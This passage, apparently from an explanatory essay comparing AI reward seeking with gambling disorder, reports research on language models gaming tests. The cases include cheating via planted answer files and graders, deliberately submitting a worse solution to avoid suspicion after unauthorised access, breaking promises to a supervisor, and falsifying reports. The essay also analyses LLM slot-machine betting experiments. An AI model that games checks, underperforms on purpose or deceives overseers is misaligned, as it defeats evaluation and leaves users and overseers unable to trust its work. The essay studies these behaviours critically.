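Better models still have this problem. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, so METR considers neither figure a robust measurement.

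Rates also depend heavily on the model and the task. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted ways to cheat in 21 text-based games, such as a hidden file containing the solution, and had 12 models play each game three times in a row. The models cheated in 17.2% of these runs on average, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In further tests with five models, harder games generally led to more cheating. Forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it, and telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference.

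Reinforcement learning seems to make models exploit flawed rewards more often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models, each with one model from before this training and one from after. In one of its eight settings, a model has to complete several written tasks, but the file for one task is empty. The model has information showing that the grader only checks that every answer is present and in the right format, so it can score well by inventing an answer. Across all the settings, the later model in each pair exploited such flaws between 32% and 170% more often. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others, as expected if training had mostly used mathematics and code. Part of the rise may reflect ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in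 the harder tasks to cheat.

A model can also carry what it learns in one setting into another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports on a small Qwen model that was trained first on examples and then by reinforcement learning in an environment where it could cheat. Its hacking rate on a separate set of programming problems rose from 3% to 38%.

It is less clear that hacking leads to worse behaviour in general. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a study by the AI company Anthropic in which models that learned to hack also went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training, or telling the model during training that the hack was allowed each reduced this. When Sid Black and colleagues repeated the study with openly available models in 2026, the models hacked consistently but developed the other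 problems only some of the time.

METR recommends repairing the grader when someone finds a flaw. Punishing the model whenever a monitor catches it hacking could teach it to hack in ways the monitor misses.

### Is hacking addictive?

Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive" because of how models behaved in an experiment with Wordle, a word-guessing game. Three models played ten games while remembering the earlier ones, and the answer was in a hidden file. Models often needed several games to find the file, but once a model had read it, it almost always did so again.

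The word "gambler" is misleading here because the file's answers were right every time, so opening it again was a good way to win. The models that found the file may also have been the most likely to look for it, in which case the first hack didn't cause the later ones. A better test would put wrong answers in the file after the fifth game. A model that kept using them and kept losing would look more like a compulsive gambler.

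### Knowing and doing otherwise

Some compulsive gamblers play even though they say they will lose. Language models can also act against what they say is right. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics chip task respected the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Adding an instruction not to cheat hardly changed how often o3 planned to hack another task. It planned a hack in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

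*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate case from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would have looked suspicious.

These models resemble cheats more than addicts. They knowingly went against somebody else's wishes, whereas a gambler who expects to lose acts against their own interests. People given the same opportunity usually don't take it. METR pays people for good scores on its tasks and knows of only one who hacked a task as the models do. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few of them did.

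Anthropic found something closer to compulsion while training Claude Opus 4.6. In the model's system card, a public report on its abilities and risks from February 2026, Anthropic calls this behavior "answer thrashing". In one geometry problem, the model correctly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 but then wrote 48. It corrected the mistake, then wrote 48 again. After several rounds, it wrote that a demon had possessed it and submitted 48.

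The answer key for that problem wrongly gave 48, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48. When Anthropic's researchers traced the source of the answer, they found an internal feature that pushed the model towards saying "48" and was already active while the model was reading the question. The model had apparently memorised the rewarded answer, which overrode its reasoning.

The boat shows no such conflict. In the geometry problem, part of the model's processing opposed the trained response, and the model's output described this conflict, but the model gave the trained response anyway. Features that Anthropic associates with panic and frustration were active in some episodes of this kind, but the panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that showed no sign of distress. None of this shows that the model felt anything.

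These episodes also differ from gambling in important ways. Each concerned a single answer, and Anthropic saw no distress of this kind in ordinary pilot use. More importantly, training still rewarded the model for answering 48, whereas a gambler at a losing machine keeps playing even though it takes more money than it pays out. Researchers could make the two cases more alike by correcting the answer key to 24 and counting how many times the model must be rewarded for that answer before it stops writing 48.

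### Is the gambler's reward excitement?

The boat also earns a high reward, and it fails only in that people wanted it to race. A gambler who plays for money loses the reward he seeks, so the comparison seems not to hold.

The comparison is more accurate if the gambler's reward is excitement, or the absorption that slot players call the zone. Winning money would then correspond to finishing the race, which other people take to be the point of the game, and a loss disguised as a win would correspond to hitting another target in the lagoon. This would explain why learning the odds so often fails to stop people from gambling, since the odds concern only the money. Information about its position in the race would likewise not stop the boat from circling, because its reward comes from hitting targets.

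Players' choices give this reading some support. Most of the regular slot players in the casino experiment by Dixon and colleagues preferred the game with frequent small payouts, although both games cost players money at the same rate. Something besides money evidently mattered to them, as Schüll's interviews in Las Vegas also suggest.

But someone who played only for absorption should bet small to make the money last. On a machine that returns 92.4% of the stakes, $100 buys about 6,600 spins at 20 cents each but only about 350 at $3.75. Yet the first sign on the diagnostic list is a need to bet more and more. Excitement explains this better than absorption does, since a bigger bet is presumably more exciting and small bets may become less exciting over time. The boat's targets, by contrast, are worth the same on every lap.

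Loss chasing is harder to reconcile with the idea that gamblers play only for excitement. A person who goes back to recover $500 is trying to get money. If excitement were the only reward, last week's losses would matter only because they left the person less money to gamble with.

The boat also never tries to leave the lagoon, whereas many people with gambling disorder repeatedly try to stop. An agent with a single reward has no competing goal that would give it a reason to leave its loop, but a person cares about many things. A theory of compulsive gambling that treats excitement as the reward still has to explain why excitement outweighs those other things at the machine but not the next morning.

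Gamblers' own accounts can't settle the question. Many report little enjoyment, but if wanting and liking are separate, people may be strongly drawn to something they hardly enjoy.

The excitement reading probably fits some slot machine players well but is a poor fit for people who bet to get out of debt. Researchers could measure how much money players will give up for a more absorbing game with worse odds. If people with gambling disorder give up no more than other regular players, absorption probably isn't what sets them apart.

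### Pursuing reward or repeating what paid

The comparison so far depends on the assumption that a trained agent is trying to get its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) challenged this assumption for agents that learn by policy gradient methods. A reward in training simply makes the actions that led to it more likely, so such an agent can learn to act well without representing the reward or aiming at it.

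Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For example, a reward optimizer that is rewarded for eating pizza would choose the reward over the pizza if it could have only one.

Suppose OpenAI's engineers had ended the boat's training and then disconnected the score. The boat would have kept circling for no reward. It could have been repeating behavior that had been rewarded in training, or aiming for points without knowing that the score was disconnected. Reward hacking in tests is ambiguous for a similar reason. METR notes that its tests don't give the models any reward, so a model might cheat because it is aiming for a high score or because training reinforced cheating.

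Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate the two explanations. They changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents in which the grader rewards one style of code, such as single quotation marks, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
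2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared the results.

A model that only repeats old habits should write much the same code in both cases, while one that aims for the grader's approval should follow the grader each time. The other authority is necessary because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it.

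The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It identified the right target in nearly every comparison, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

They then applied it to four versions of o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader more, while their preferences among the other authorities changed much less. The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it could complete its task only with that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

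| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A fixed habit of breaking promises can't explain the second row, because both copies came from the same model and differed only in the documents. This is strong evidence that some trained models act on beliefs about what earns reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

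These results are consistent with Turner's claim that reinforcement learning need not produce an agent that aims at reward, and the early version of o3 was much less sensitive to the grader. Højmark and colleagues also can't tell whether the late version treats approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might instead aim at having its actions reinforced, or at being the model that people deploy, and all of these aims could look alike in training. Or training may have just reinforced a habit of working out what the grader checks and then doing it. In these tests, an agent with that habit would behave the same way as one that pursues reward.

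The finding is also limited to certain models and tasks. The rise was weaker and less certain on two of the four main coding tests, and models sometimes failed to recall the documents. Results also differed widely between two models that other researchers had trained to hack. On one style of code, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This suggests that a model can learn hacking as a fairly narrow skill, without becoming much more responsive to the grader's preferences.

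### Habit and desire

Addiction researchers have a similar dispute. Some think drug use begins as the pursuit of a reward and becomes a habit that situations trigger automatically. Others think people with addictions are still pursuing something they want, perhaps far more than they like it.

Psychologists test for habit in animals much as Højmark and colleagues tested o3. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unappealing, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some, and let it press the lever again without delivering any food. If the rat presses less, it was working for the food, but if it presses as much as before, it was acting from habit. Habit is more likely after long training on a single lever.

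Nobody can easily spoil a gambler's excitement in this way. Teaching gamblers the odds is a poor substitute, because it lowers only the winnings they expect. Those who keep playing may be acting from habit, or may never have been playing for the money.

Someone who invents a new story to borrow money, or drives to another town because the local casino has banned them, is finding new means to an end, which takes more than habit. Pressing the button again a few seconds after the last press is much more likely to be habit. A compulsive gambler may well go to the casino out of desire and stay at the machine partly from habit.

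The versions of o3 became more sensitive to what earned reward as training went on, while the rats became less sensitive. A likely reason is that o3's training was more varied. A rat in a box can rely on one action that always works, but a language model is trained on many different problems, and finding out what the grader rewards works in nearly all of them. Claude's 48 was a fixed answer to one particular problem and was much more like a habit.

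## Do language models gamble as problem gamblers do?

The tests of o3 and Claude in the previous section examined the effects of training on a language model. Other researchers take a finished model, offer it a losing game and record its bets. In the best-known experiment, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave each model $100 to play a simulated slot machine. Like the losing machine in the first section, it paid three times the stake on 30% of plays. To end up with the most money on average, a model should have stopped at once.

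The first version of the study tested four models. The latest version, for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, adds two models and a long series of controls.

### The slot machine experiment

In each round, the model received a prompt with its balance and recent results, then chose to bet or stop. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose its own stake, with a minimum of $5. The researchers could also add any of five sentences to the prompt:

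- set a target amount and base decisions on it
- maximise the reward
- the machine may have a hidden pattern
- a win pays three times the stake
- the win rate is 30%

These sentences can be combined in 32 ways, so with two kinds of betting there were 64 conditions. Each model played 50 games in each condition, or 3,200 in total.

| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average rounds, $10 bets | Average rounds, chosen bets |
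|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

Part of this difference is arithmetic. A player betting $10 a round needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and most of these games were shorter than that. A model that chooses its own stake can lose it all on one bet. Gemini went bankrupt in 769 games where it chose its bets, and in 320 of them it lost everything on its first bet.

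Bet size doesn't explain GPT-4.1-mini's results, though. When it could choose its bets, they averaged $10.80, hardly more than the fixed $10, but it played about three times as many rounds. Being able to choose seems to have kept it playing longer.

Bankruptcy rates also make the losses look larger than they were. GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in a fifth of the games where it chose its bets, but it lost only $11 a game on average because some of its other games ended in profit.

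### Did the models chase their losses?

Lee and colleagues measured risky play in several ways. *Betting aggressiveness* is the average share of its balance that a model stakes, and *extreme betting* is the proportion of rounds in which it stakes at least half. In the first version of the paper, *loss chasing* was the proportion of losses followed by a larger bet. In that version, they combined the three measures into an "irrationality index", with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and found that prompts with a higher index led to more bankruptcies, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.93. Some correlation was almost inevitable, because a model that stakes a large share of its balance is likely to go bankrupt quickly.

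Another weakness of measuring bets as a share of the balance is that a player who never changes the stake will seem to grow more aggressive while losing. A $10 bet is 10% of a $100 balance but 20% of a $50 balance. In LLaMA's games, the share staked tended to rise from round to round, with an average correlation of 0.44 when the model chose its bets and 0.11 when bets were fixed. Fixed bets can't escalate, so the 0.11 must come from changes in the balance. The higher correlation suggests real escalation, but the shrinking balance had more effect on games with chosen bets because they lasted longer and ended in bankruptcy more often. Comparing stakes in dollars would avoid this problem.

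The first version does measure loss chasing in dollars, and the results show little sign of it. Across the four original models, the next bet was larger after only about 7% to 10% of losing streaks, but after 14.5% of single wins, rising to 22% after five wins in a row. The models also continued more often after wins (81% to 89%) than after losses (76% to 80%). Most human betting records show the same preference for chasing wins, as an earlier section described. The models had more money to bet after a win, which could partly explain their pattern.

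The models kept playing after four in five losses, which is a lot of play on a losing machine. But wins encouraged them more, so this is weak evidence that losses drove them to gamble. The diagnostic sign also concerns returning in a later session to win back losses, and each of these games was separate.

### Targets that move

The second task was an investment game in which the model could choose among three gambles or stop and keep its money. For LLaMA and Gemma, the gambles offered a 10% chance of 9 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, or a 50% chance of 1.8 times. All three lose 10% of the stake on average, so if either model chooses one more often than the others, it is favoring more or less risk. Each of the six models played 1,600 games, with maximum bets of $10, $30, $50 or $70.

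Asking the models to set a target raised their average bankruptcy rate from 18.7% to 35.7%. Nearly all of the increase came from the four commercial models, whose rate rose by 24.5 percentage points. The rate for LLaMA and Gemma rose by 2 points, which could be chance. Many replies from the GPT models broke off before stating a decision, so the scoring program used the last option mentioned. But Claude and Gemini gave complete replies, and setting a target raised their bankruptcy rate from 34% to 53%.

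Models also raised their own targets during play. This happened in 25% to 37% of games with a target prompt, depending on the prompt and the group of models, counting only amounts that a model clearly called a goal or target. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had $200 and said it was now aiming for at least $500. In a slot machine game from the first version, a GPT model with $260 set a target of $400, bet everything and won. It then had $780, nearly twice its target, but bet it all on the next play and lost.

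Large bets can make sense for a player who has been given a target. Suppose a model is told to turn $100 into $200 on the slot machine. If it bets $10 at a time, it succeeds about 25% of the time. If it always bets just enough to reach $200 with one win, or everything it has when that isn't enough, it succeeds about 45% of the time. The machine keeps an average of 10 cents of every dollar bet, so a few large bets lose less than many small ones. The model still goes bankrupt in the other 55% of games, so a high bankruptcy rate can result from following the instruction well.

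That defence doesn't cover a model that reaches its target and keeps playing, which does resemble a gambler who promises to leave after winning $500 and then stays. But the prompt may have encouraged this. In an example from the sixth round of a slot machine game, the prompt still includes a request to set a target, as if the model had never set one. Researchers could test whether the model raises its target without being prompted to by showing it the original target and asking only whether to continue.

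### The freedom to choose again

Models that chose their own bets may have gone bankrupt more often only because they could bet more. To test this, Lee and colleagues compared fixed bets with chosen bets of up to the same amount. They tested three models, using the prompt with all five extra sentences and 50 games for each condition.

| Fixed stake or maximum | GPT-4o-mini, fixed → chosen | GPT-4.1-mini, fixed → chosen | Gemini-2.5-Flash, fixed → chosen |
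|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% → 2% | 0% → 12% | 8% → 16% |
| $30 | 0% → 20% | 2% → 40% | 12% → 66% |
| $50 | 4% → 26% | 30% → 56% | 66% → 84% |
| $70 | 0% → 40% | 2% → 56% | 20% → 62% |

The models went bankrupt more often when they chose their bets, even though those bets were smaller on average than the fixed ones. The clearest case is Gemini at $30. It played almost every game under both rules and bet about the same amount ($29.60 when the bet was fixed and $27.20 when it chose), but it went bankrupt more than five times as often when it chose.

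A four-step comparison on LLaMA looked for the part of this freedom that matters:

| Rule for the stake | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model chooses every round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model chooses every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

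Letting the model choose its stake once made little difference to the bankruptcy rate. The rate jumped when the model could choose a new stake each round, including after a loss.

The first row is an awkward baseline because a model that loses $70 of its $100 can't place the same bet again. According to the appendix, the program then staked the whole remaining balance. To continue after a first-round loss, a model in this row therefore had to risk its last $30, while a model in the third row could continue with a small bet. That probably explains some of the reluctance to bet again in the first row.

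It can't explain the whole jump. LLaMA's average bet was similar in the second and third rows, and most first bets of around $37 left enough money to bet the same amount again after a loss. When Lee and colleagues tried three other fixed stakes, LLaMA never went bankrupt in more than 15% of games. The freedom to choose again evidently matters, at least for this model on this machine.

It is less clear why choosing the stake matters. A model that sets its own stake decides how much to bet as well as whether to bet. A smaller bet can look like a sensible compromise between quitting and carrying on, and the model can keep making such compromises until its money is gone. Being asked for an amount may also steer the model towards naming one rather than quitting. An experimenter could test this by asking for an amount every round but always staking $30.

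The result did not hold in the investment game. For the same maximum bet, letting the models choose their stakes mostly made games longer without sharply increasing bankruptcy. The size of the permitted bet mattered far more. With fixed bets, the bankruptcy rate rose from 5.8% at $10 to 46.5% at $70.

### Learning during play is ruled out

Earlier explanations that depend on learning from rewards can't apply here in their usual form. A language model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers set during training, and these stay the same throughout the game, so wins and losses don't strengthen or weaken a habit of betting. Only the balance and the list of recent results in the prompt change, and past bets can affect the next decision only through that text.

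A language model can adapt to the information in its prompt, but no reward schedule trains it as it bets. Its betting must therefore result from its earlier training, the wording of the prompt, or how it works out its answer.

### How much is the prompt?

Prompts clearly account for much of the models' behavior. The two GPT models in the matched comparison never went bankrupt when none of the five sentences was added to the prompt, whatever the maximum bet and whether or not they chose the bet size themselves. When all five were added and the models could bet any amount up to $70, one went bankrupt in 40% of games and the other in 56%.

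The first version reported that bankruptcy rose almost in a straight line with the number of added sentences, and compared this to information overload in people. A simpler explanation is that longer prompts are more likely to include the two sentences that most encourage risk, which tell the model to set a target and to maximise reward. The target instruction appears in a fifth of prompts with one added sentence and in every prompt with all five. To test for overload, researchers would need to add sentences unrelated to winning.

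The two versions of the study also print different prompts for what seem to be the same games. In the first version, the basic prompt states the odds and the target sentence tells the model to double its money to $200. In the latest version, the basic prompt leaves out the odds and the model chooses its own target. The results for the four original models are identical, so the two descriptions can't both be right. The game in which a model set itself a target of $400 fits the later wording better. If that wording is correct, only a quarter of the prompts gave the model both numbers it needed to work out that playing the machine loses money on average.

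### Poor calculation

Lee and colleagues checked whether stating both the payout and the win rate helped four of the models.

| Model | Bankrupt with both numbers | Bankrupt with one or neither |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.2% | 20.0% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 32.2% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 79.0% | 70.1% |

The models did worse when the prompt gave both the payout and the win rate. Prompt length doesn't explain this, because every combination of the other three sentences appears equally often in each column of the table. Stating the odds therefore didn't protect these models. Mentioning the threefold payout may even have encouraged them to gamble, since in the first version this sentence alone raised bankruptcy. Lee and colleagues attribute the worse results to longer prompts, because among prompts with the same number of added sentences, those with both numbers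 led to fewer bankruptcies. But that comparison is unfair, because a prompt with only two added sentences can't give both numbers and also ask for a target or tell the model to maximise its reward.

Stating the conclusion worked much better. In another experiment, the researchers told five models that the game loses money on average and that stopping immediately is best. When the models could choose any bet up to $70, this reduced the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to 0% for Gemma. The two GPT models never went bankrupt, with or without this information. Gemini and Gemma could apparently act on the right answer when given it, but often did not derive it or treat it as relevant on their own.

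LLaMA still went bankrupt in 47% of games, down from 82%. Of the models, it came closest to behaving like a gambler who knows the odds and plays anyway. However, LLaMA-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and it may have failed to connect the statement with its next choice.

Research on single bets also suggests that some odd choices come from misunderstanding the task. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models bets with equal chances of a gain and a loss. The fitted results implied that several models that answered without reasoning first were more willing to accept a bet when the possible loss was larger, which makes no sense as a preference. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering gave losses and gains about equal weight.

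### Patterns copied from human text

Language models learn from human writing, some of it about gambling, so they might produce a gambler's choices because those choices are a likely continuation of the story. Some of their explanations sound like a gambler's. One GPT model wrote that a win could help recover some of its losses, then bet its last $80 and lost. Claude described a run of losses as a possible "cold streak".

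Lee and colleagues searched the replies for such language and found that five of the six models wrote about recovering losses more often when they could choose their bets. The search relied on keywords that nobody had checked against human judgment, and words like "recover" can also appear in warnings. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4.1-mini wrote that it might be tempted to bet more to recover its losses faster, but that doing so could use up its money.

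*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that models' ratings differed between gains and losses, as people's feelings do, but their choices did not show this asymmetry. A loss counted 0.88 to 1.59 times as much as an equal gain, depending on the model, and most of the evidence for *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily, was weak and inconsistent. When a gamble and a sure amount had the same average value, most models took the gamble on 11% to 38% of trials, with GPT-4o-mini the exception at 57%.

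The best evidence that language models make human-like choices involves wording. People often prefer a safe option when outcomes are described as gains, and a risky one when the same outcomes are described as losses. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found this pattern in all six models, which chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often with the loss wording. They also gave the scenarios to 198 students, who chose how much to read about the options. When students read little or nothing before deciding, the difference was 19 points, though the students always saw the gain scenarios first.

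This effect could in principle produce loss chasing. A player who is $40 down can quit and accept a certain loss of $40, or bet again for a chance to avoid it. But the models that played slot machines raised their bets more readily after wins than after losses, so the effect was either absent there or too weak to show.

Lee and colleagues also tested direct imitation by adding a sample game to the prompt, with either cautious or escalating bets. Only Gemini, when it could choose its bets, clearly followed the example, going bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious sample and 52% after the escalating one. Errors in the balances shown after wins made the escalating game look more profitable, which may explain part of that difference. LLaMA's bankruptcy rate hardly changed, at 81.5% and 82.0%. Copying a game in the prompt differs from reproducing patterns learned in training, so these results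 are only indirect evidence against the latter. A stronger test would compare models trained with and without writing about gambling.

Training on human ratings might make models imitate people even more. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues gave psychologists' questions to models from 2023 and 2024. Larger and newer models reasoned better about probability. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten probability questions correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. But the more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people do. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six, compared with one of six for Claude 2. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is partly responsible, but they didn't test this, and six questions are very few. Telling the models to think like a rational investor made both kinds of answer more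 rational.

No single cause explains how all six models gamble. The prompt matters most for the two GPT models, which avoided bankruptcy until the added sentences encouraged risk. Gemini and Gemma improved once they had the result of the calculation. LLaMA often kept playing regardless. All six may well get their language from imitation, but the evidence that imitation drives their bets is weak.

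### What changes the bet inside the model

Lee and colleagues also examined the internal states of Gemma and LLaMA. A language model's internal state is the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. A *direction* is a particular pattern of change in those numbers, which researchers can add or remove to test its effect.

The researchers built one direction from the models' own bets by taking the average internal state before bets that were unusually large for the balance and round, then subtracting the average state before unusually small ones. Adding this direction to Gemma raised its bets much more than 20 random directions did, and removing it lowered the average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of the balance. In LLaMA, removing the direction lowered the average bet from 21.1% to 15.9%, and adding it at high strength raised the average bet.

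A second direction came from features that predict risky betting. For Gemma, the record of the game explained 14% of the variation in risk, and adding the features raised this to 20%. Although the features helped predict risk, adding or removing the direction based on them had no reliable effect on bets in either model. A direction fitted to make the same prediction from Gemma's raw internal state did raise bets, so the problem seems to lie in the features rather than in using prediction to find a direction.

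This is a useful warning for anybody who wants to control a model through features that merely predict its behaviour, but it provides little evidence about addiction. The successful direction separates large bets from small ones, and a model that bets different amounts must represent that difference somehow. Researchers could probably also find a direction for choosing long words over short ones, and it would not be evidence of addiction.

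The same direction also had only partial effects in other games. Lee and colleagues predicted the results of ten combinations of directions and games in Gemma before running them. Seven predictions were correct, but they had set a threshold of eight. The three wrong predictions all involved a wheel-of-fortune game in which Gemma already played 82% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

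### Newer models

The six models tested on the slot machine date from 2024 and 2025 and are small or designed to be cheap. Lee and colleagues leave the most capable models to future work. A better model would not necessarily stop gambling at once. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, gambled more, showed less loss aversion and chose more consistently.

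Gambling more isn't always worse, though. In *Large language models capable of distinguishing between single and repeated gambles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 bets that gained 750 yuan on average. Both models accepted more often when they could play repeatedly, but GPT-4 was more cautious than GPT-3.5. Accepting more often was reasonable because repeating these bets makes an overall loss less likely, whereas repeated play on a machine that loses money on average makes it more likely.

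Models also differ consistently in their approach to risk. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that each model's approach stayed largely the same as its opponents changed. This fits the wide range in the slot machine results, from 5% to 72%, and makes general claims about how language models gamble doubtful.

The most relevant evidence on models from 2026 comes from *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), which tested repeated choices rather than betting. Models had to choose between two actions with given probabilities, ten times in a row. When the probabilities were equal and the prompt included their earlier choices, five models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, switched actions 80% to 99% of the time, whereas a fair coin switches half the time. People who think heads is due after tails make a similar mistake, although these models were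 producing a sequence rather than predicting one. A short history in the prompt can therefore still strongly affect a current model's choices, and the slot machine prompts also contained one. Running the slot machine on current models with and without that history would show whether it also affects their betting.

### From "addiction" to risky behaviour

The first version of the study concluded that AI systems had developed "human-like addiction mechanisms at the neural level" and were doing more than mimicking their training data. Finding internal features that affect betting can't establish either claim, because a model that had learned to imitate gamblers would also need such features.

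News reports repeated or strengthened the claim. Ynetnews' *Top AI models show signs of real gambling addiction* compared the models' loss of control to people's. WDEF's *Study Finds Popular AI Bots Show Signs Of Gambling Addiction* treated the remark about recovering losses as demonstrating compulsive behaviour. It also quoted the business professor Ethan Mollick, who said more cautiously that the models aren't people but don't behave like simple machines either.

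In the latest version, Lee and colleagues add a disclaimer about craving. This concession is important because reckless betting alone isn't gambling disorder, and many signs of the disorder concern life outside the game. The models had no money of their own to lose, and nobody observed them trying and failing to stop. Their bets were self-defeating for a user who wanted to keep the $100, and that is reason enough not to let such a model manage money unsupervised.

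## Which features of gambling disorder come from the person, and do agents have them?

The six language models in the previous section gambled very differently on the same slot machine, and people also respond very differently to the same games. According to the worldwide estimates in the first section, about 97% of people who had gambled in the past year had not done so problematically.

A slot machine's design alone can't explain that difference, because every player gets the same design. Researchers have therefore compared how people with and without gambling problems learn, explore, wait for rewards, plan and cope with low moods. Reinforcement-learning agents have close counterparts to some of these traits and lack others entirely.

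### Learning from wins and losses

Wiehler and Peters (2024), in *Decomposition of Reinforcement Learning Deficits in Disordered Gambling via Drift Diffusion Modeling*, gave a simple learning task to 23 men who gambled regularly and 23 male controls. Sixteen of the gamblers met the threshold for gambling disorder, and the other seven had one to three signs of it. On each of 60 trials, participants chose between two abstract images. One image paid one euro 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time, and participants kept a tenth of their winnings. The controls chose the better image on about 80% of trials and the gamblers on about 68%.

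To find out why, the researchers fitted a model to the choices and to the time each choice took. The model assumes that a person gathers evidence about which image is better and responds once the evidence passes a threshold. The gamblers' thresholds fell faster during the task, so they came to decide on less evidence. The values they had learned also influenced their choices less. But their learning rates did not reliably differ from those of the controls, and brain scans gave no credible evidence of different prediction errors, so the gamblers apparently learned the values about as well as the controls did.

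*Individuals with problem gambling and obsessive-compulsive disorder learn through distinct reinforcement mechanisms* (Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did find a difference in learning between 17 problem gamblers and 34 controls. On trials where people could win a point or get nothing, the gamblers learned more than the controls from results that were better than expected and less from results that were worse. That could matter a great deal because, by the calculation in an earlier section, learning even 15% less from losses is enough to make the losing machine look worth playing.

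However, on trials where people could lose a point, learning rates did not clearly differ. Slot machine players risk money on every play, so nobody knows whether the gamblers' unusual learning would carry over to slot machines. Suzuki and colleagues also tested 29 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who likewise learned less from disappointing results when trying to win points but had far fewer gambling problems than the gamblers. So learning too little from disappointment can't be enough to cause compulsive gambling.

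An agent has settings that match all these measurements. It can have separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, and another setting, β (beta), controls how strongly values influence its choices. A common rule for choosing between playing and leaving is

P(play) = 1/(1 + e^−β(Q_play − Q_leave))

where Q is the estimated value of each action. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and a larger β makes it choose the better-looking action more consistently.

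This rule gives a rough idea of how much the gamblers' lower accuracy might matter. Suppose an agent has learned that the two images are worth 0.8 and 0.2. It picks the better one 80% of the time if β is about 2.3, and 68% of the time if β is about 1.3. At the losing machine, where a play is worth −$0.10 and leaving is worth 0, the agent plays in 44% of rounds with the higher β and 47% with the lower one. Both figures are high because ten cents is a small difference under this rule. The lower β barely changes how often the agent plays, and neither agent would ever prefer the machine to leaving.

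An engineer can therefore copy the gamblers' test results by changing one number, without creating an agent that gambles compulsively. Gambling disorder also involves harm, distress and failed attempts to stop, and no setting of the learning rate or β produces these.

### Exploration and repetition

The same 46 men also chose repeatedly among four options whose payouts changed over time. *Attenuated Directed Exploration during Reinforcement Learning in Gambling Disorder* (Wiehler, Chakroun and Peters, 2021) used this task to separate two kinds of exploration. In *directed exploration*, a person tries an option because they know little about it. In *random exploration*, they sometimes pick, for no particular reason, an option that looks worse. The gamblers did less directed exploration than the controls, but about as much random exploration.

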